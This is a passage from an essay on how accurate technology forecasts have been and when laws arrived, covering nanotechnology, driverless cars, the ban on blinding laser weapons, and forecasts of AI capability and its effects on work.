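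The chemistry has advanced, though. Most of the relevant recent work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Ralph Merkle, one of the people whose calculations Drexler cited against Smalley. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, attached pairs of carbon atoms to a silicon chip at chosen places. They worked at four degrees above absolute zero, with molecules that stood upright on a surface, each holding a carbon pair at its tip. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot, then brought the spot and a molecule together in tiny steps, with the voltage off so that only the movement drove the reaction. The carbon bonded to the chip and came away from the molecule when they pulled back.

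They repeated this nine times to form an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also made short chains by attaching more carbon pairs to the first ones. Individual steps succeeded 84% to 97% of the time.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) at the same company also removed atoms. With a standard approach, their first tool added carbon about half the time, in 107 of 197 attempts. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. It could remove about ten atoms in sequence.

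These results count against part of what Smalley wrote. The researchers did precise chemistry by mechanical movement in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and made it reliable in the way Drexler had suggested, by changing the molecules and preparing the site. But the list of reactions is still short. Drexler expected the reliability of a computer, while Cowie and colleagues achieved 93% for a single carbon pair. At that rate per step, a nine-step pattern would come out perfect only about half the time, and a hundred-step pattern less than once in a thousand attempts. The researchers can check and sometimes repair their work, but a machine able to copy itself would probably need millions of correctly placed atoms, and would have to do its own checking.

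Legislators eventually acted on nanoparticles. The European Union adopted rules on cosmetics in 2009 that have applied since July 2013. They require companies to notify the authorities before selling most cosmetics containing nanomaterials, and to put "nano" after the ingredient's name on the label. Specific requirements for nanoparticles under the EU's general chemicals law followed only in January 2020. In 2007, the British government's science advisers complained that it was paying for too little of the safety research the academies had requested.

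Even a warning about products already in shops took nine to fifteen years to lead to binding rules. The delay seems to have done little damage so far. In 2008, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos, but no epidemic like the one asbestos caused has appeared in people. It is too early to rule one out, since asbestos can take decades to cause cancer.

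### Driverless cars, always a few years away

Driverless car executives had a strong incentive to say that the technology was close. They were competing for investors and engineers, and a company that admitted it was 15 years from a product would have struggled to attract either.

| Date | Company | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Tesla | Elon Musk expects "complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
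| August 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in taxi services by 2021 | Argo AI, the start-up developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft | Most of its rides in autonomous cars within five years | People were still driving nearly all of them in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Large-scale driverless taxi services in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 |
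| March 2018 | Waymo, owned by Google's parent company | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its service by about 2022 | Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| April 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | It had none in 2020 |

These are some of the bolder forecasts, so they don't show how wrong the industry was on average. But they came from leading companies with access to the best private data. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded in April 2019 that the industry had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive.

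Early demonstrations were misleading. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car. The ride showed that a car could drive itself on an ordinary street but revealed very little about safety, because most driving is easy and dangerous situations are rare.

Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The calculation starts from the death rate on American roads, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the probability that it would cover *n* miles without killing anyone would be roughly e^(−λ*n*), where λ is 1.09 divided by 100 million.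 That probability falls to 5% at about 275 million miles.

### The laws that passed and the bills that stalled

Some states passed laws on driverless cars long before there was a service to regulate. Nevada passed its law in 2011, and its rules took effect in March 2012. California followed with a law in September 2012 and began requiring permits for tests in September 2014. Companies testing there had to report every collision and disclose once a year how often a person had taken over from the software. From April 2018, California also allowed tests and services without anyone at the wheel, under separate permits.

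Arizona took the opposite approach. In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing, and asked little of the companies beyond a licensed operator and insurance. When Uber started a service in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit, California cancelled the registrations of its 16 cars. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them.

In Washington, the belief that driverless cars were nearly ready was an argument for legislating quickly. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without a recorded vote. At the time, each manufacturer could sell up to 2,500 cars a year that did not meet existing safety standards, such as the requirement for a steering wheel. The bill would have raised that limit to 100,000. It would also have required companies to explain to the federal government how they were keeping the cars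 safe, and barred states from regulating the cars' design or performance.

A Senate committee unanimously approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that October. Several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein of California, then blocked it. They objected that it would stop states from setting safety rules even if the federal government never wrote any. Both bills died when that Congress ended.

### The harm that immature cars did

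On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded its record of her movements each time, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and was relying on a safety driver, who was watching a television show on her phone.

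Uber's software was much less capable than its competitors'. The *New York Times* reported that the company was struggling to reach an average of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 miles in California. An official who called driverless cars "not feasible yet" in 2018 would have been right about Uber's cars, and the flaws that made them unready caused Herzberg's death.

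The accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 also involved a situation the engineers had not prepared for. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her as well. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

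False claims about how close a technology is can also be dangerous. While Musk was promising full autonomy, Tesla was selling Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needed constant supervision. In 2024 federal regulators linked drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes and criticised the name for encouraging people to trust the system too much. It is hard to say how much Musk's forecasts contributed to the misuse.

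The danger seems to fall as the technology improves. Waymo's employees have found that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The company has an interest in that result, but it has released the crash data for others to check. A regulator who waits until a technology works well may therefore miss its most dangerous period. Rite Aid's inaccurate facial recognition and crude early deepfakes also did harm before the technology worked well.

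### What early laws gained and cost

California's early start was most useful after the Cruise accident. Twenty-two days later, on 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. The department didn't need a new law to suspend the permits because it had issued them. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. If Congress had passed the 2017 bills, Cruise might have argued that California no longer had the authority to judge the cars' performance.

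A permit system did not guarantee good decisions. Less than two months before the accident, another California agency had let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials complained that its cars were obstructing fire engines. The early laws also had gaps. Police could not give an ordinary traffic ticket to a car without a driver, and California's 2024 law to fix this did not take effect until July 2026.

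The clearest drawback of California's rules was that they led Uber to leave. They may also have delayed some services, since Waymo first opened driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix, in October 2020. Keeping Uber in California might not have saved Herzberg, because a safety driver there could also have been watching television. But Uber would have had to publish how often its drivers intervened, and those figures might have alarmed someone before the crash.

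The rules did not keep the industry out for long. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. By that month, Waymo was open to the public in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

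Driverless taxis are an established service, but still a small one. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo had planned to have 20,000 cars in 2022, so if it succeeds, it will be about five years late. The business is also expensive. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though the division also includes other ventures.

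### Dating the late arrivals

For nanotechnology, the claim, *c*, dates from the academies' report of July 2004. For driverless cars, the claim was that the capability was near. Their lead times start from Musk's forecast of December 2015, except those for the fleet of 20,000, which start from Waymo's announcement of March 2018.

| Capability or harm | First demonstration (*d*) | First documented use or harm (*u*) | First binding rule (*r*) | Lead time |
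|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Has not occurred | Has not occurred | None | Still running after 22 years |
| Manufactured nanoparticles in consumer products | By the 1990s | By the 1990s, in sunscreen | July 2013, for cosmetics in the EU | None |
| Driverless taxis open to the public in one area | October 2015, in Austin | October 2020, near Phoenix | March 2012 in Nevada; April 2018 in California | Nearly 5 years |
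| A fleet of 20,000 driverless taxis | Has not occurred | Has not occurred; Waymo plans it for the end of 2027 | The same | Still running after more than 8 years |
| A test car kills a bystander | Not needed | March 2018, in Tempe | March 2012 in Nevada; September 2014 in California | 2¼ years |

Nanoparticles were used in European cosmetics for roughly 20 years without rules. Nevada and California had rules for driverless cars before both the first public service and the first death.

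Deferring a law on self-replicating machines has done no harm so far. The academies' judgment about these machines would have held up even if their report had left out nanoparticles, but the report would have been much less useful. The academies' scientists also had no replicator to sell or protect from regulation, whereas most of the people who called autonomous weapons or dangerous AI distant had an interest of that kind.

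A legislature that believed driverless-car companies in 2015 would have hurried to finish a law within two years. The first public service was almost five years away, but an Uber car killed someone after only a little over two.

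## Blinding laser weapons, banned before they were used

Nevada and California had rules for driverless cars before the first public service opened. In arms control, the best-known example of a law that preceded a weapon's deployment is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans laser weapons designed to blind people. States adopted it on 13 October 1995, when several prototypes existed but no army had such weapons in regular service.

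For years before that, most governments doubted that the weapons were real. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In October 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that there was little discussion because the vast majority of states didn't know about the research and thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the later negotiations. A few governments that were interested in the weapons opposed the proposal, and the conference merely asked states to take care when developing new weapons.

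Most governments' view of the technology was already out of date. Sweden told a UN committee in November 1987 that lasers whose main effect would be to blind soldiers permanently were already technically possible. Britain had put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on some of its warships in the early 1980s, although its defence secretary later mentioned only tests of temporary dazzling.

### The expert meetings and the military objections

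The ICRC searched military journals, found evidence that the research was real, and held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. The experts considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons on any scale, how badly the weapons would injure people, and whether a treaty was desirable.

The eye focuses visible and near-infrared laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes the beam about 100,000 times more intense. The resulting burns and bleeding can destroy central vision, and doctors cannot repair the damage.

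The US Army's most senior lawyer had already set out the case against a ban in September 1988, in a memorandum that the ICRC reproduces as *United States, Memorandum of Law*. He argued that bullets and shell fragments also blind soldiers, and often kill them, so a laser is the more humane weapon. He also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because an army could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank while using a laser to measure the distance to the tank, but could not aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

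These objections do not depend on how well the weapons work. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) answered the first objection by pointing out that armies were not developing lasers as an alternative to killing. Once a laser had blinded a soldier, the other side would probably shoot him.

At the last ICRC meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries joined the experts in a personal capacity. The participants disagreed about whether the law of war already prohibited blinding people with lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule anyway.

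### The prototypes and the American reversal

The CCW's first review conference was meant to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for permission to discuss anything else. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed it, but a single objection could block the protocol if the conference decided by consensus.

The United States had an unusually large programme to protect. By one estimate it had spent more than $400 million on research and testing, and Human Rights Watch identified prototypes of five American laser weapons. The military had sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but had not used them. The closest to production was the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. The Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away, and planned to buy about 2,500.

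Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was also looking for customers. In the spring of 1995 it exhibited the ZM-87, a 73-pound laser on a tripod, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales material advertised that the laser could injure eyes at a range of two to three kilometres.

Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign for a ban. Many ministries had still believed that such weapons would probably appear "only in the distant future - if at all", which is very close to what Alistair Burt told the House of Commons about autonomous weapons in 2013. The ministries could hardly go on believing this once a company was handing out sales leaflets. Governments had therefore waited for a demonstration, and they had time to act only because neither company had begun large-scale production.

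In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in support of a ban. The defence secretary, William Perry, ordered a review, which found little enthusiasm among senior officers. One official said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. On 31 August the Army's contract for the first 50 rifle-mounted lasers was approved. The next day, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and announced that the United States would support negotiations.

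Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded this policy to protect its existing weapons, because the Army described the rifle-mounted laser as a device for disabling enemy sensors. But on 5 October, as negotiators in Vienna were settling their text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme. By 1996, there were also signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale.

### What the protocol prohibits

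The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only "one of their combat functions". It also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. The United States had proposed only the words "specifically designed", which the French delegation understood to mean "exclusively designed". The ICRC insisted on stating the broader meaning because a manufacturer could otherwise have escaped the ban by giving its weapon a second use.

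Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Accidentally blinding someone this way does not break the ban, but armies must train their soldiers and take other feasible precautions to avoid it. Dazzlers, which are meant to overwhelm sight only temporarily, are also legal, as are lasers powerful enough to destroy a drone or kill a person.

The protocol doesn't ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that a ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

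The ban also has a gap concerning optical equipment. It protects the naked eye and people wearing glasses or contact lenses, but it allows incidental blindness from lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars leaves them undamaged but burns the eyes of the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception would not cover such an injury because it would be deliberate. That seems the better reading, though a government that wanted to keep such a weapon would probably disagree.

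### Defining the weapon by the injury

Nobody in Vienna proposed a technical description of the banned weapon. The ICRC thought writing one would be extremely difficult and would considerably delay the protocol.

A limit on power, for example, would have worked badly. A military range-finder can reach a peak of about one megawatt and is itself dangerous to the eye, while the ZM-87 was advertised at fifteen megawatts. A limit low enough to cover smaller blinding weapons would also have banned equipment that every modern army used. A list of banned wavelengths would have been no better, because engineers can build lasers that switch wavelengths.

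The delegates named the injury, so the text covered any laser later designed to cause it, whatever its size or power source. They also didn't need to agree on when such a weapon would work well enough for armies to want it, so a forecast that it was decades away would not have been a reason to reject the text. Scharre and Lamberth's advice to base preventive rules on what a weapon is meant to do fits this case well.

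The delegates still had to define permanent blindness, and some governments wanted a numerical threshold. They chose eyesight worse than 20/200, a standard based on eye disease, although a specialist had told them it was a poor measure of laser burns. But the definition depends on human eyes, which will not change as lasers improve.

The definition's main weakness is that it depends on the designer's purpose, which is easy to disguise. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that dazzles people at one distance will permanently blind them at a shorter one. Norinco advertised the ZM-87 as causing temporary blindness at ten kilometres, so it could have sold much the same machine as a dazzler by changing the advertising.

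### Compliance and the spread of dazzlers

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and 109 states had joined by 2024, according to the United Nations. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)*, conclude that the ban is also customary law and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor who criticizes using the protocol as a model, still called it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she wrote that no signatory had ever violated it. No confirmed violation has become public since then.

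Accusations involving other lasers have become common, however:

| Date | Accuser | Alleged incident |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | United States | Chinese personnel in Djibouti aim lasers at American aircraft, causing minor injuries to two pilots |
| February 2020 | United States | A Chinese destroyer aims a laser at a patrol aircraft near Guam |
| February 2022 | Australia | A Chinese warship aims a laser at a patrol aircraft north of Australia |
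| February 2023 | Philippines | A Chinese coast guard ship aims a laser at a Philippine one and blinds members of its crew |
| July 2025 | Germany | A Chinese warship aims a laser at a surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea |
| November 2025 | Britain | The crew of the Russian ship *Yantar* aim lasers at the pilots of a patrol aircraft |

TWZ's *German Surveillance Plane Targeted By Chinese Warship’s Laser In Red Sea* (2025) recounts all but the last of these incidents, which comes from the Royal Navy (2025). None is good evidence of a violation. Nobody has shown that the victims lost their sight permanently, and the type of laser is often unknown. In the German case, Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with laser over Red Sea* reported that it was unclear whether the laser was a weapon. The countries involved were also at peace with each other, and the negotiators had intended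 the protocol for armed conflicts. Austria proposed applying it in peacetime too, but the others did not agree.

A more serious accusation, that a Chinese ship had blinded a Filipino soldier with a laser, spread on Facebook in late 2026. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found it was fake.

States have thus kept to the ban while making much more use of lasers that fall just outside it. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq, and navies now have models ranging from handheld devices to large systems on ships. In August 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down three drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels, according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). The protocol evidently did little to hold back laser technology, though this had been one of the main worries in Vienna.

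### Whether it is a precedent for autonomous weapons

When CCW states first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014, Human Rights Watch urged them to show the same vision as they had on blinding lasers. It developed the comparison the following year in *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to the delegates, which makes five main arguments:

- States banned blinding lasers largely because they found them abhorrent, without waiting for casualties. Many people feel the same way about letting a machine decide whom to kill.
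- Some delegates in Vienna wanted to protect civilians from lasers. Human Rights Watch considers autonomous weapons a much greater danger to them, because the machines would have trouble telling civilians from soldiers.
- Both weapons are likely to spread. The ICRC had warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle, and experts thought rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this persuaded armies that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon.
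- Governments that disagreed about existing law could still agree that a specific rule would make it clearer.
- The ban did not harm legitimate technology. Armies still guide weapons with lasers, and surgeons use them to correct people's eyesight.

Human Rights Watch conceded that the blinding laser was a single weapon that would not have transformed warfare, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It thought this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof replied that the same difference makes governments less willing to give them up.

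Crootof listed twelve conditions that tend to help a weapons ban succeed, and found that only one, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers met many more. Armies understood what the lasers would do and could often get the same result with a dazzler, and the ban was narrow and clear. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and go where people would not survive. Some were already in service, and there was no agreed way to distinguish them from the ones campaigners wanted to ban. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously. Crootof still wanted new rules, preferably a framework treaty with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability.

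Crootof is right about military value, and some of the best evidence comes from the campaign for the laser ban. Human Rights Watch concluded in 1995 that the military usefulness of these lasers was "very limited", partly because a soldier firing one could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. Autonomous drones are much more useful, as the jamming in Ukraine has shown. But the lasers still mattered to the US Army, which had defended their legality for years and was still buying them the day before Perry changed the policy. Nobody seems to have examined carefully what they were for until a ban became a serious prospect.

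Protocol IV's definition applies only partly to autonomous weapons. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone, so a treaty cannot identify the weapon by the injury. It could identify the weapon by what it does, as the American definition does by referring to selecting and attacking targets. That also avoids having to predict the technology, but it covers the guns that protect ships. A ban limited to autonomous weapons designed to attack people would be much more like Protocol IV.

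Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to detect. The blinding laser protocol has no inspections, but an army that blinded many soldiers would leave patients whom doctors could examine. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators needed the drone's wreckage and an unencrypted computer to work out how it had chosen its target.

The precedent is most useful against Russia's 2017 argument that a lack of working samples was an obstacle to regulation. Agreement was easier in 1995 because blinding lasers were not in regular service, so no army depended on them and the United States could cancel its programme with little loss. The comparison was much stronger on this point in 2014 than it is today, because armies are now using weapons with some autonomy.

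### Dating the claim and the ban

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Feasibility claim (*c*) | October 1986, when most governments thought the weapons were science fiction |
| First demonstration (*d*) | By early 1991, when the United States had sent two prototypes to the Gulf |
| First documented use (*u*) | None confirmed |
| First binding rule (*r*) | July 1998, for a protocol adopted in October 1995 |

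The claim that blinding lasers were not yet feasible was more a widespread assumption than a formal argument, and it was wrong about the technology within five years at most. But the lead time has still not ended after 40 years, and the time without rules is zero because there was no confirmed use before the ban.

Blinding laser weapons may have been used before they were banned. During the Gulf War, an American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and immediately lost sight in his left eye. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reports that the ICRC considered him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. That conflicts with the ICRC's statement when the protocol took effect, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), which celebrated the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed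 on the battlefield. Doctors found burns consistent with a laser, but they may have come from a range-finder. If it was a weapon, the lead time was a little over four years and the ban came seven years late.

The protocol took almost four years to go from written proposals in August 1994 to a binding rule. If Norinco had found buyers in 1995, armies could have been using blinding lasers well before the ban took effect.

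## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

The British academies correctly forecast in 2004 that self-replicating machines were a long way off, while most driverless-car companies' forecasts were wrong by years. Researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI with dates or probabilities.

In recent years forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Older predictions of human-level AI, and many predictions that AI would replace workers, were overestimates.

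### Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". They were nowhere near it in 1985. He had some grounds for optimism, because in 1956 a program he had helped to write proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. He seems to have assumed that a computer that could do something most people find very hard would soon be able to do what they find easy. But recognising a cup or walking across a room turned out to be much harder to program than logic.

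Many forecasts resembled Simon's. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Sceptics have a decent reason to discount the next prediction, because the expected date has kept moving back for sixty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and people still repeat this. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it marked which people were experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

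### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model could then solve about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, progress that Steinhardt thought surprisingly fast. A Google model reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022.

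The forecasters did better on the other three tests. They underestimated progress on exam questions in 57 subjects, predicting a score of 57.1% when the actual score was 67.5%, and slightly underestimated progress on video recognition. They overestimated progress on classifying images altered to fool the classifier, a problem on which companies were spending much less than on language models.

A larger exercise followed in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics and others "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record at predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the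 probabilities the two groups had given to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

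A 2.3% forecast is not necessarily wrong when the event happens, but all four of these events happened. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to treat them as one large surprise than as four.

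The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole tournament. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. A good short-term record is therefore little help so far in deciding whose warnings or reassurances about 2100 to believe.

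### What AI researchers expected

Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. They ask people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Part of that shift may reflect a change in respondents, because the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. But the researchers also expected most narrower tasks to be achieved sooner. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049, but in 2023 they expected it by about 2030, according to AI Impacts.

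Some narrower forecasts can already be checked, unlike the forecast of when AI will be able to do every task humans can. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some researchers were asked about machines that could do every *task* and others about machines that could do every *occupation*. The median answer to the second question was 2116, almost 70 years later than the median answer to the first, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. A minister could therefore cite the survey to support either acting quickly or waiting. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and showing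 the full range of answers along with the median.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that Grace's group surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. One question was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

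On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. How often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its importance, but the increase is so large that any reasonable ranking would show it.

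### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more frequent survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions roughly monthly. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes. The sceptical quarter turned out to be badly wrong, as did anyone who expected it to take until the late 2030s.

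Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with the results. He had argued in public that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, but he reports his own misses as well as other people's:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd; most of the panel expected less) | 94% by September 2026 |
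| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd; the average was well below this) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most of the panel) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
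| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The adoption forecasts in the last two rows were also too slow, though by much less than the mathematics and programming forecasts.

The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed one of the panel's most quoted numbers, presenting 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked panellists to guess what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A panellist who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to choose "rapid", would have given about the same answer. The institute corrected the error after readers pointed it out.

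The panel's more recent questions will take longer to score. Its ninth round covered catastrophes and cybercrime, and its tenth, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

### Radiologists and other forecasts about work

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. If medical schools had taken his advice, there would now be a serious shortage. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places.

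Hinton later said he had meant only reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI has become good at finding particular conditions in images, and hospitals use hundreds of programs that do this. But radiologists spend well over half their time on other work, such as talking to patients and advising other doctors. A program that spots one disease very well may miss another, or work less well with a different hospital's scanner.

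AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August and counted four as missed, including Hinton's remark. The other three were that AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk), and that AI agents would join the workforce that year (Sam Altman of OpenAI). The forecast of an Olympiad gold medal came true. This is a very small sample, and the website chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. The verdict on Altman is also debatable, since some companies were already using agents in 2025.

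Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He calculates that people who expected the advances the leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That error is small for an investor and hardly matters for a legislature. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

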